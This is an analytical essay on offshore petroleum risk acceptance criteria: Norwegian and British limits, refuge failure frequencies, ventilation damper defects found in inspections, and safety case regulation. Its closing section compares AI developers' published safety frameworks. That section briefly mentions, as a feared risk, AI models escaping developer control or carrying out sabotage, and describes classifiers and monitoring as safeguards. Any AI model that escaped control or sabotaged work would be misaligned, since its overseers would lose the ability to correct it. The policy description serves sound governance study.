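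Abrahamsen and colleagues found that the limits on personnel risk had very little influence. They formally applied throughout platform design, but companies had set them so generously that the calculated risk rarely came near them. Analysts spent much of their effort confirming what everyone already knew. Their results also often arrived late, because consultants did the calculations while a separate engineering contractor designed the platform, and both the contractor and the operator had to approve the reports. By then the designers had sometimes made the decisions that the analysis was supposed to inform.

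The state's limit of 1 in 10,000 had more effect. Vinnem identifies it as the criterion that influenced new designs, as do Abrahamsen and colleagues. It could affect a design even before anyone had calculated the risk. Project managers are under pressure to finish a platform cheaply, and may have left by the time it proves awkward to operate. Safety engineers could use the limit to warn them that a cheap layout might later fail the explosion analysis, and so get a more robust one.

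The state's risk limit influenced platform designs, while the companies' own limit hardly did. This may be the most useful comparison in the Norwegian record, because the same companies and analysts worked with both kinds of limit on the same platforms. It doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the limit, however, because the two limits also covered different things. The state's limit covers particular functions that a designer can protect with a wall or a longer distance, while the companies' fatal accident rate (FAR) averages over every danger on board. A company-written limit on escape routes might have worked better than a company-written FAR.

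Even an effective limit can lead designers to make a plant less safe. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of shutdown valves in a process plant. Each extra valve is another place where gas could leak, so the usual calculation shows a higher leak frequency. But extra valves can also simplify maintenance by reducing the number of steps that workers must do in the right order to avoid a leak. The calculation largely misses this benefit, so a designer who wants the lowest figure may leave out valves that would have made the plant safer.

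The regulator's view of risk also moved away from single numbers. The Maritime Executive's *Norway's Offshore Regulator Redefines Risk* reported that the authority now defined risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty". A familiar type of platform and a prototype can both have a calculated FAR of 5 and meet a limit of 10, although the prototype's figure may be little more than a guess. Abrahamsen and colleagues concluded that upper limits on calculated risk are useful mainly for platforms that are neither thoroughly familiar nor very new. For familiar platforms, engineers can simply require solutions known to work. For very new ones, the calculation is too uncertain to guide a decision, and it is better to build in a margin for surprises.

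### The argument that authorities should set the limits

Seven years after Aven and Vinnem proposed doing without limits, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) argued in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* that if a country decides to have limits, the authorities should write them. They reasoned that limits written by industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

Their argument starts from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. A decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. An operator doing this counts its own gains and losses, but a disaster also harms people who have no part in the operator's decision, such as a fishing community whose coast is covered in oil. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and Abrahamsen and colleagues used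 the idea in 2020 to explain why operators tend to invest less in safety than society would want. An operator that ignores part of the damage will generally accept more risk than society would, and will set its limit accordingly.

A hypothetical operator can build its platform to one of three standards. A disaster would cost the operator £1 billion and society as a whole £5 billion, including the operator's loss. The table gives yearly amounts in millions of pounds, and each total is the cost of the safety measures plus the expected loss from a disaster.

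| Yearly chance of disaster | Cost of safety measures | Operator's expected loss | Operator's total | Society's expected loss | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **1.3** |

The operator's cheapest choice is a risk of 1 in 5,000 and society's is 1 in 10,000, even though nobody has miscalculated or behaved recklessly. Moving from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 costs £300,000 a year and saves the operator only £100,000 but society £500,000.

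The example assumes that both sides know the costs and probabilities, that they care only about average losses, and that the operator never pays for the damage to others. If the law made the operator pay the full £5 billion, and it had the money, it would also choose 1 in 10,000. A small company might go bankrupt before paying it all, so a larger bill would have less effect on its choice. The two choices can also match by chance. For example, if a disaster cost society only £1.2 billion, 1 in 5,000 would be best for both sides.

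The operator has little reason to write even a limit of 1 in 5,000. Suppose the measures cost £900,000 a year instead of £500,000. The operator's total at 1 in 5,000 rises to £1.1 million, and it would rather stay at 1 in 1,000. If it has adopted 1 in 5,000 as an absolute limit, it has to pay anyway. It could have chosen either standard after learning the price if its limit had been 1 in 1,000. A strict limit only takes options away from the company that writes it. Abrahamsen and colleagues accordingly described weak criteria as the right choice from a company's point of view, and saw few or no examples of operators tightening theirs over time. Vinnem likewise thought that companies kept the FAR of 10 to leave room for unconventional designs.

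The best reply is that authorities may know too little to do better. The operator knows which improvements are feasible on its own platform and what they would cost. Suppose the only improvement available on an old platform would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but for £6 million a year instead of £800,000. Society's total cost would be £6.5 million, more than the £5 million expected loss without the improvement. A regulator that applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 to every platform would make society worse off in this case. A fixed limit might also rule out a new design that was better overall but scored badly on the regulator's chosen measure. And if the state decides what is safe enough, companies may go back to treating safety as the state's job, which the 1985 reform was meant to prevent.

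Abrahamsen and colleagues accepted much of this. An authority that cannot foresee the consequences of an ambitious limit will probably choose a less ambitious one, which may also be weak. HSE's lenient limit of 1 in 1,000 is an example. The 2012 argument therefore gives good reason to expect company limits to be too loose, but it doesn't show that any particular state limit will be better. Norway's limit of 1 in 10,000 for safety functions shows that a state can set an effective one, at least for new platforms and for functions that designers know how to protect.

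Abrahamsen and Aven cited Britain as a country where the authorities formulate risk acceptance criteria. For individual risk that was true in practice, though not formally.

### The reviews of 2020 and 2021

By the time the regulator commissioned Proactima's evaluation, the question was whether operators should have to write criteria at all. Proactima compared three systems, and Vinnem added a stricter one, shown in the last row of the table below.

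| System | Must operators write limits? | Does the state write limits? |
|---|---|---|
| General principles only | No | No |
| Intermediate | No | Some |
| Present system, improved | Yes, possibly with reasons | Some |
| Stricter requirements | Yes, with reasons and a plan for revising them | Yes, or it controls the level companies choose |

Abrahamsen and colleagues considered an improved version of the present system the most interesting in practice and the least risky to introduce, but wrote that recommending one of the alternatives would take much more study. If Norway kept its present system, they wanted the regulator to consider making companies justify their criteria and to review which limits the state should set itself. They also wanted companies to use analysis to understand risks and compare options, rather than mainly to confirm that a platform met the criteria.

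Vinnem suspected that the team preferred general principles without compulsory limits, and he advised against this, although he and Aven had proposed something similar in 2005. He explained that the industry had changed. In 2001 large international companies with long Norwegian experience ran all the production installations, and they were fairly willing to spend extra on safety. From 2005 a tax refund for exploration brought in many smaller companies that watched costs more closely, and the fall in the oil price after 2013 made every company do the same. In his view, the industry's attitude had gradually shifted from continuous improvement to "good enough".

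If Vinnem is right, removing the limits would leave safety dependent on general duties that already worked badly. In a 2006 review for the regulator, Preventor found some companies practising "negative ALARP", using cost-benefit analysis to show that they did *not* need to adopt accepted good practice. Whewell complained of the same misuse in Britain. But Vinnem's account of changing attitudes rests largely on his own long experience of the industry. He cited one industry project as an example of "good enough" thinking, and its leaders denied that they paid less attention to reducing risk than traditional analysts did.

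Vinnem's first choice was for the regulator to influence the level of the criteria through the plan for development and operation, the only document in a Norwegian field development that the authorities formally approve. The operator would have to include its limits in the plan, justify them, and explain how it would revise them during the life of the field. If the regulator found the limits too weak, the authorities would not approve the plan. This would require a more outspoken regulator. Vinnem had earlier found its comments on the plans for two projects very brief, with no mention of important uncertainties in the chosen designs.

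His second choice was to keep the rules and change the supervision, so that companies could no longer leave a limit untouched for 20 years. The regulator could start this within months, while new rules would take years. His third choice was a system with design criteria only. He also advised against large changes before 2030, partly because a temporary tax concession was about to produce a rush of new projects, and it would be odd to overhaul the system just before what might be Norway's last big round of offshore construction.

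The regulator held a seminar on the two reports in November 2021, forty years after the first Norwegian limit. In *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia* (2021), Haugen, a professor and risk consultant, said that safety had improved enormously in those forty years, but that the industry had changed so many things at once that nobody could be sure which of them had worked. Vinnem acknowledged in his slides that neither report had examined what produced the good results. The evidence that company limits had little influence on designs is fairly strong, but nobody has measured how many lives the whole system of criteria saved.

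The debate also involved a small group of people. Aven co-wrote the papers of 2004, 2005 and 2012 and the 2020 evaluation, and Vinnem was his co-author in 2005. Their agreement that company limits are weak is therefore less independent than the number of publications suggests, although others can check that the FAR of 10 did not change.

### What followed

The regulator commissioned a further comparison from Proactima. While that work was under way, Ersdal, one of the regulator's specialists, gave a presentation titled *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*. His slides described acceptance criteria as "a method, not a goal". A provisional table, scored with smiling and frowning faces, favoured general principles over strict numerical limits, especially for new technology about which little is known.

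The finished report, *Risikoakseptkriterier* (Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023), was less decisive. It scored the four systems on qualities such as continuous improvement, flexibility, transparency and the expertise the regulator would need, and none stood out. General principles scored well on flexibility but would make it harder for outsiders to understand a company's decisions. Stricter limits would be clearer, but companies might end up with different requirements for each installation and have trouble applying them to new designs. The choice depended largely on how far people trusted companies to want the same level of safety as the authorities.

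Aven and colleagues observed that the lack of a clearly better system could be an argument for keeping the existing one, since changing the rules takes time and carries its own risks. Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* described the report as part of the basis for its further work on the subject. The duty in section 9 remained in place. Ersdal had predicted that practice would probably change little under any of the systems, because companies could keep using their old criteria even if the law stopped requiring them.

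### Newfoundland's target levels of safety

Newfoundland had a requirement similar to Norway's, although Vinnem called Norway the only industrialised country with such explicit requirements. Newfoundland attached its requirement to the approval of a development plan, much as Vinnem proposed. Under the Newfoundland Offshore Petroleum Installations Regulations of 1995, an operator applying to develop a field had to submit a safety analysis of the production installation at the concept stage. With its application, it also had to define and submit "target levels of safety" for the risk to life and the risk of damage to the environment, covering every phase from construction to removal. The operator had to base these targets on quantitative assessment where it could show that the data were good enough, and on qualitative assessment where numbers were unsuitable.

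Newfoundland's offshore petroleum board received the targets while it was still deciding whether to approve the development. This gave it an advantage over HSE, which after 2006 could only comment on an early design. But the Regulations did not specify how strict a target had to be, so the operator still made the first proposal, and the board needed its own view of what was safe enough to challenge it. Canada replaced these Regulations in 2024 with new framework regulations for offshore petroleum operations.

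## Recalculation, plant condition and the British regime, 2006 to 2026

In 1992 HSE suggested a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 for refuge failure, and it still used that benchmark in the 2020s. An unchanged limit can still lose its effect if analysts change what they calculate or the platform deteriorates, and HSE documented both kinds of problem in Britain. Whether companies also loosened their own limits is much harder to establish, because those limits appear in safety cases that outsiders rarely see.

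### Platforms that crews only visit

The clearest evidence of misleading calculations is in HSE's instruction to inspectors about normally unattended platforms. Some analysts had multiplied the yearly temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF) by the fraction of the year that people were aboard.

Suppose the refuge on such a platform would fail four times in 1,000 years, and crews are aboard 10% of the time. The multiplication gives

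$$4 \times 10^{-3} \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{-4}$$

The refuge is four times worse than the 1 in 1,000 threshold, but the safety case shows a figure less than half of it.

The same multiplication is correct for individual risk, because a worker who is ashore cannot die in a fire on the platform. If a technician spends 5% of the year there, and a refuge failure would kill everyone inside, his yearly risk from refuge failure is 4 in 1,000 multiplied by 5%, or 2 in 10,000. But the time the refuge stands empty does not lower its failure rate, which is still 4 in 1,000 a year while a crew is aboard.

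The error matters most for people who visit such platforms for a living. If teams visited ten identical platforms one after another, so that each was occupied for a tenth of the year, all ten safety cases would show a passing figure of 4 in 10,000. But on every day of the year, somebody would be relying on a refuge four times worse than the threshold.

The multiplied figure also assumes that accidents are no more likely when people are aboard, but maintenance can cause leaks, as it did on Piper Alpha. If half of the refuge failures in the example happened during visits, the refuge would fail with people aboard twice in 1,000 years, which is five times the multiplied figure and still above the threshold.

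HSE told inspectors to look at the figure before the multiplication. If it is at or near the threshold, they should ask the duty holder to review the calculation, the definition of the refuge, its structure and the approach to protecting it. The duty holder should then make improvements until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The duty holder may not simply recalculate the TRIF downwards. HSE may accept a recalculation on less cautious assumptions, but the revised safety case must document, explain and justify every change.

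This puts the burden of proof in the right place without forbidding better models. But it relies on an inspector noticing the multiplication, which is easy to miss if the safety case gives only the final figure. HSE did not publish how many companies had made the error or whether they had previously quoted correct figures. The practice is documented, but it is only an inference that any company adopted it to pass. A consultant could easily have carried the step over from the individual risk calculation out of habit.

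### How bad the air must get

An analyst calculating a TRIF must also decide when conditions inside the refuge count as failure. HSE's *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore* lists values for inspectors to use when checking a company's assumptions. The survivable level is the highest exposure that carries a negligible chance of death and does not reduce people's ability to escape.

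| Condition | Survivable for a short time | Survivable for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 140°C for 5 minutes | 75–80°C for 60 minutes |
| Carbon monoxide | 1,000 parts per million for 5 minutes | 500 parts per million for 30 minutes |
| Carbon dioxide | 3% for 15 minutes | 2% for 30 minutes |
| Oxygen | 15% for 5–10 minutes | 17–18% for 60 minutes |

The values for short exposures are for people on their way to or from the refuge, and those for longer exposures are for people waiting inside. For carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, the longer-exposure values cover only half an hour. A refuge usually has to last for an hour, so the analyst needs a further assumption for the second half hour.

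HSE also lists lethal levels. About half of the people who breathe carbon monoxide at 1,900 parts per million for 30 minutes, nearly four times the survivable level, would die. Well before then, they would have headaches and impaired vision, and they might be unable to organise an evacuation. An analyst who counts the refuge as failed only when people die will therefore report a much longer endurance than one who counts it as failed when they can no longer think clearly.

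A simple calculation shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose smoke containing 2,000 parts per million of carbon monoxide surrounds a refuge, leaks in at a steady rate and mixes evenly with the air inside. If the refuge exchanges a fraction $\lambda$ of its air each hour, the concentration inside after $t$ hours is

$$C(t) = 2{,}000 \times \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

Companies measure leakage by pressurising the refuge and timing the pressure drop. HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006) gives 0.35 air changes an hour as the usual performance figure and 0.25 as the figure that builders of new refuges work to. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following times.

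| Refuge counts as failed at | 0.25 air changes an hour | 0.35 air changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 parts per million | 69 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 1,900 parts per million | 12 hours | 8.6 hours |

If the refuge must last an hour, the tighter one passes at 500 parts per million and the leakier one fails. At 1,900 parts per million both pass easily. If this smoke reached the refuge in one fire out of ten on the invented platform, the fire would add either 1 in 5,000 or nothing to the TRIF, depending on the analyst's choice of limit and the state of the door seals. (The calculation is crude. Leakage in a real fire depends on wind and pressure, and carbon monoxide accumulates in the blood, so people could be in trouble before the air reached either limit.)

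HSE has commissioned more realistic models. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* describes how to use a refuge's pressure test results to estimate how long it will stay usable. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on integrity testing for offshore installation temporary refuges* (2017) gave companies a standard method for those tests. HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* (2022) describes a separate model for heat, which matters because workers under heat stress may make bad decisions about whether to leave. Its developers called the model an extensive simplification because it treats heat as flowing in one direction through the refuge wall. They recommended it for judging changes such as extra insulation or a lower air change rate.

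HSE allows companies to use markedly different vulnerability values if they justify them. It also advises analysts to avoid optimistic values and use a "cautious best estimate", because combining pessimistic values could make a company spend unreasonable sums. A company that had used very pessimistic values in the 1990s could therefore follow HSE's advice by switching to cautious best estimates, and report a lower TRIF for an unchanged refuge.

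New knowledge can also raise the calculated risk. *Managing Fire and Explosion Hazards on Offshore Ageing Installations* (Holmes, Connolly and colleagues, 2009), written by specialists from HSE and its laboratory, reported that newer explosion models predicted higher pressures than the designers of many platforms had known about. The old standard for a one-hour fire wall was also inadequate, because it assumed burning wood or paper, not oil or gas. But better understanding of some fires, and of how well water sprays control them, could reduce the calculated risk. HSE has clearly allowed for recalculation in both directions. Whether British TRIFs fell overall as a result is guesswork without published figures from before and after.

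### Seventeen ventilation systems

A company can use sound methods and still report a wrong risk figure if its equipment does not work as the analyst assumed. In the early 2000s HSE grew more worried about the condition of offshore equipment, and two workers died in 2002 as a direct result of equipment failures. HSE responded with Key Programme 3 (KP3), a series of inspections from 2004 to 2007. Powell (2008), the head of HSE's Offshore Division, reported in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that the programme covered nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 duty holders. The sample was about 40% of all British installations, but HSE had targeted the inspections, so installations in poor condition may be overrepresented.

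According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, or green if it was in order. A committee later reviewed the reports and settled on one score for each topic on each platform. Offshore Technology reported that the physical state of the plant scored red or amber on 58% of installations.

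Inspectors also tested equipment, including the dampers in refuge ventilation systems, which are shutters in the air ducts that should close when detectors sense smoke or gas. HSE found that many safety cases assumed the dampers would be available about 99% of the time. In 2005 and 2006 its inspectors tested 17 of these ventilation systems and found serious defects in eight and minor defects in another five. Most of the defects were dampers that did not operate as designed.

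If each system had been in order 99% of the time, inspectors would have had an 84% chance of finding all 17 in order.

The effect on a risk calculation can be large. Take a platform with the same once-in-500-years fire as the invented one, where smoke always reaches the air intakes and the refuge fails whenever the dampers stay open. With the reliability assumed in the safety case,

$$\text{TRIF} = \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

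If the dampers failed as often as inspectors found serious defects,

$$\text{TRIF} = \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{8}{17} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}060}$$

The refuge would go from 50 times better than the threshold to barely meeting it. This is close to a worst case, because a serious defect does not always mean that the damper would have stayed open. The sample of 17 systems is also small. But the true reliability could be much better than eight failures in 17 suggest and still be far below 99%.

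Many of the dampers had corroded hinges, and some companies' tests were too weak to reveal problems. A control room operator could signal the damper directly and watch it close, but this did not test whether the smoke detector would have sent the signal. In several recent cases, detectors had taken minutes to detect gas at the intake. HSE wanted "full loop" tests, in which someone applies smoke or gas to a detector and checks that the damper shuts.

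Frequent testing matters because a seized damper stays seized until somebody finds it. Suppose a damper seizes once every two years on average. If it is tested every three months, it will typically have been stuck for six weeks when the fault is found, so it is out of action about 6% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 2% and weekly tests to about 0.5%. Only the weekly test would support a claim that the damper is available 99% of the time. HSE's guidance recommended monthly operation of the dampers in one passage and weekly tests in another, but it warned that three months was normally long enough for hinges to corrode.

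HSE described refuges as "leaky boxes", even with the dampers shut. Air gets in around doors and windows, and through the drains of unused cabins once the water in the U-bends has evaporated. HSE recommended a pressure test at least every three years, and preferably every two. A series of such tests would directly measure one kind of drift, the faster loss of pressure as a refuge ages. Holmes and colleagues added that modifications to a platform could leave the air intakes in the wrong place, even without any corrosion.

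### How the equipment got worse

KP3 documented a gap between the safety cases and the equipment. The gap had not necessarily grown since HSE accepted those cases, because some dampers may never have been 99% reliable, but the history makes deterioration likely. Powell described how low oil prices and cost-cutting in the 1990s had reduced the offshore workforce and maintenance, which led to an overall decline in the condition of structures and equipment.

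Some companies had not reversed the decline when prices recovered. According to the KP3 report, as quoted by an MP in Hansard's *North Sea Oil and Gas Industry* (2009), some companies seemed to tolerate the decline, knowing they would probably sell the platforms. Such a company saves the cost of new dampers and leaves the buyer with an old platform and a safety case that assumes the dampers work.

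Managers also did not always have the information to notice. Companies are supposed to set a performance standard for each piece of safety-critical equipment, such as the longest time a valve may take to close. Powell reported that many standards were too general to measure, and that companies often had no acceptance criteria to confirm that equipment met them. Offshore workers did not understand how the safety case related to the equipment they maintained. Brighton and colleagues had worried about this in 1995, when they found assumptions about equipment buried in QRA documents.

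Powell also pointed out that benchmarking costs against other companies put steady pressure on senior managers to cut them, while no similar process pressed managers to cut risk. A fixed risk limit is a poor substitute for such a process, because a manager learns only that the last calculation put the risk below the limit.

Mobile drilling rigs were generally in better condition than fixed platforms. One likely reason is that oil companies audit a rig thoroughly before and during hire, so its owner can lose money by neglecting it. But rigs did no better than other installations at maintaining safety-critical equipment. Within that equipment, refuge ventilation, refuge doors and water sprays were a significant concern, and Powell noted that all three had been key issues at the time of Piper Alpha.

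The findings were better for the main structures and for the main pipework and vessels containing oil and gas, which companies had reasonably well under control. Chris Allen of Oil & Gas UK, the industry's trade body, told Offshore Technology that he did not accept that the installations were unsafe, since HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they were. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a platform can run for years with a seized damper that is needed only in a fire. Allen did accept that operators had cut back too far on maintenance in the 1990s.

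HSE used its enforcement powers more during KP3 than during the first assessments. Between March 2005 and October 2007 it issued improvement or prohibition notices over the condition of equipment on 18 occasions, against companies including Shell, BP and Total. The first assessments had led to one notice by March 1995. The two periods are not strictly comparable, but inspectors who could watch a damper fail had firmer grounds for a notice than assessors who could only question a number in a safety case. A newspaper's freedom of information request made some of the companies' names public.

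### What later inspections found

HSE reviewed progress in 2009. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that companies had satisfactorily resolved all the problems behind the original red scores, and that general maintenance had improved. HSE was still concerned about smaller operators taking over ageing platforms, since maintenance records could be lost in a sale or a change of software. Companies had also not consulted safety representatives effectively on safety cases, although the law had required this since 2006.

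The record on leaks was more mixed. According to figures in Hansard, major releases of oil and gas levelled off at four or five a year, then fell to none in 2008–09. But there were still 60 to 70 "significant" releases a year between 2005 and 2008. This is the next category down, and it would have included the leak that destroyed Piper Alpha.

Ageing remained a problem, and HSE's next large programme, Key Programme 4, looked at how companies managed it. Cooper and Brooker, in *Offshore*, reported that the programme involved 33 inspections onshore and offshore, and that about half of Britain's fixed platforms were approaching or had passed the end of their expected lives. Duty holders were meant to deal with ageing in the thorough review of the safety case required every five years. As Holmes and colleagues described it, the company had to compare the case with current standards, look for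 ageing that might limit the life of safety equipment, and send HSE a summary. This review is the main point at which a company should discover that its damper is no longer 99% reliable, but it can do so only if it has tested the damper.

Energy Voice reported that a later HSE inspection of a TotalEnergies platform had found no maintenance routine for testing whether the refuge would shut itself off on a gas and fire signal. HSE had recommended this kind of test in 2006. The finding shows that at least one large operator had not learned the lesson of KP3, though a single platform is little evidence of how common the problem was.

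HSE's most recent large programme looked at management. HSE had warned the industry in 2018 that safety standards were stagnating, and the industry responded by adopting a set of leadership principles. HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging "on an unprecedented level," says UK HSE* reported that inspectors examined how 13 production operators were applying these principles between January 2022 and May 2024, and found strong engagement but also remaining risks. The engagement is encouraging, but KP3 had found companies that claimed in their safety cases to be improving continuously and had no formal arrangements for doing so.

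### The European directive and the 2015 Regulations

The next change in the law followed the explosion of the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The European Union responded with Directive 2013/30/EU, which introduced safety cases across offshore Europe. The European Commission had modelled much of it on Britain's system, so Britain had fairly little to change when it implemented the directive through the 2015 Regulations. The main additions were major environmental damage as a type of major accident, a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, and a joint safety and environmental regulator.

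The Regulations also changed the definition of a major accident. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) compares the new definition with earlier versions. An explosion previously counted only if it involved death or serious injury. Now it counts if it had a significant potential to cause either, so a company can no longer disregard an explosion that harmed nobody only by luck. For this purpose, the law also treats a normally unattended platform as if people were aboard. HSE's instruction on TRIF similarly does not treat a platform's hazards as smaller because it is usually empty.

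HSE had to review the Regulations within five years. Burger's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (2019) sets out the evidence. To assess whether the system had reduced the risk of major accidents, HSE asked duty holders, safety representatives and its own inspectors whether a safety case was the most effective way to control such risks. Of those who answered, 20 of 21 in the duty holders' survey agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors. HSE concluded that the system was still fit for purpose and had achieved its objective.

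The surveys do not support the second half of that conclusion. A respondent could believe that safety cases are the best available method and also that risk had risen since 2015. The samples were small, and most respondents had spent their careers working with safety cases. Respondents were less enthusiastic about the new Regulations, which many thought had made "minimal improvements" on the previous ones. Moving 320 installations to the new system had cost about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 each. Participants in the workshops and interviews also complained that safety cases were getting larger and harder to use.

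### The 800-page safety case

Thompson and Taylor, consultants at the firm ERM, had made the same complaint a year earlier. They supported safety cases but argued that many had become compliance documents of 800 to 1,000 pages, of little use to anyone except regulators and safety specialists. The number of regulations had grown from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Inspectors in each specialism had their own assessment template and wanted different details, so companies included everything. A safety case might have to cover the platform's lavatories and windows. The one duty holder who disagreed in HSE's survey also described the safety case as something "that few people read".

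Thompson and Taylor's explanation fits what KP3 found. If maintenance workers do not know that the case for the whole refuge relies on a damper being 99% reliable, they have less reason to worry about missing a test, and an 800-page document is a poor way to tell them. But Thompson and Taylor argued from professional experience and did not measure whether longer safety cases led to worse maintenance.

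They suggested writing a shorter version for the workforce and moving much of the technical detail into searchable databases. The shorter version seems an obvious improvement, particularly if it lists the equipment that each risk figure depends on. Moving the detail is riskier, because it could leave the most important assumptions in a database that maintenance workers never open.

Thompson and Taylor also wrote that HSE, after accepting a safety case, could comment only on material changes or on a company's failure to follow it. This overstates the problem, since the authority can still order revisions or suspend the case. But HSE does lose some leverage at acceptance, as it had by 1996, when companies were having second thoughts about improvements they had promised.

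### The unchanged benchmark

HSE has not changed its benchmark for refuge failure. Its instruction on unattended platforms, on a web page last updated in December 2020, still describes 1 in 1,000 a year as the generally accepted threshold of intolerability. The usual endurance time was still about an hour in 2006. By then HSE had broadened its definition of failure, so the benchmark was stricter on paper than it had been originally.

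The original number has also lasted longer than Pape expected when he called it an initial benchmark. Some companies may well have set stricter limits since then, but after almost thirty years HSE was still telling its inspectors to judge refuges against it.

A fixed number can become irrelevant as an industry improves, as the Norwegian limit for workers did. There is not enough public information to tell whether this has happened to the British refuge benchmark. Vinnem could compare Norway's limit with deaths per hour worked, but refuges fail too rarely for a similar comparison, and companies do not routinely publish their TRIFs. According to HSE's *Offshore oil and gas* page, its latest offshore statistics cover regulatory activity and releases of oil and gas. These may show whether leaks have decreased, but not whether a company has loosened its refuge limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.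 No documented case of a British company loosening its limit has become public, but so little of the relevant material is public that this is only weak evidence that it has not happened.

British practice in 2026 still rests largely on guidance from 2006. In May 2026 HSE was still directing duty holders to its 2006 assessment principles and risk assessment sheet. Another HSE list, updated in February 2024, still included the damper sheet. Old guidance can still be sound, and a company that followed the damper sheet would avoid most of the failures that KP3 found.

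Legal duties for carbon storage and offshore hydrogen production changed on 6 April 2026, and companies may convert some old oil and gas platforms to handle carbon dioxide. The TRIF for a refuge on such a platform could depend largely on the carbon dioxide level that counts as failure. HSE gives a concentration of 2% as survivable for half an hour and about 9% as the level that would kill half the people exposed for that time. When HSE last updated the page with these figures, in August 2022, it still described its survivable values for carbon dioxide as preliminary and under review.

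## Safety criteria written by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Developers of the most capable AI models began publishing safety limits for themselves in 2023, when no law required it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The companies worried mainly that a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems, or that it might escape its developer's control.

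Most of these limits concern what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The developer tests whether a model has reached a certain dangerous level of ability and, if it has, must have stronger safeguards in place. A similar offshore rule would require a stronger refuge on every platform holding more than a certain amount of gas, without anyone calculating how often the refuge would fail.

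### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's first policy defined "AI Safety Levels" and the safeguards required for each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

OpenAI (2023) described its framework as a "living document". The company graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It then graded the model again with safeguards in place. It could release the model only if the second grade was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. The second grade was closer to an offshore criterion than most later AI criteria were, because it was meant to measure the risk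 that remained after safeguards.

Google DeepMind (2024) set "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

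Unlike HSE's guidance, the Seoul commitments included no numerical benchmark, and no government had the job of accepting or refusing a company's thresholds.

### The versions in force in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research, including AI research.

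For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include security controls against theft of the model and "classifiers", automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. At the research threshold, it plans much more, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development work inside the company. However, it says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be.

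The research threshold is the only one with a number in it. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which multiplies "effective" computing power by nine. Double speed means two years of progress in one:

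$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic describes the level of risk in words such as "very low" or "low", not as a probability.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development as well. By severe harm, the framework means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

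Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) keeps Critical Capability Levels and adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" that call for earlier assessment and safeguards. The company has also committed to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people make weapons. The table gives Google DeepMind's threshold as worded in the previous version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

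| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Protections at least as strong as the present ones |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for people with basic relevant training in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
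| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable |

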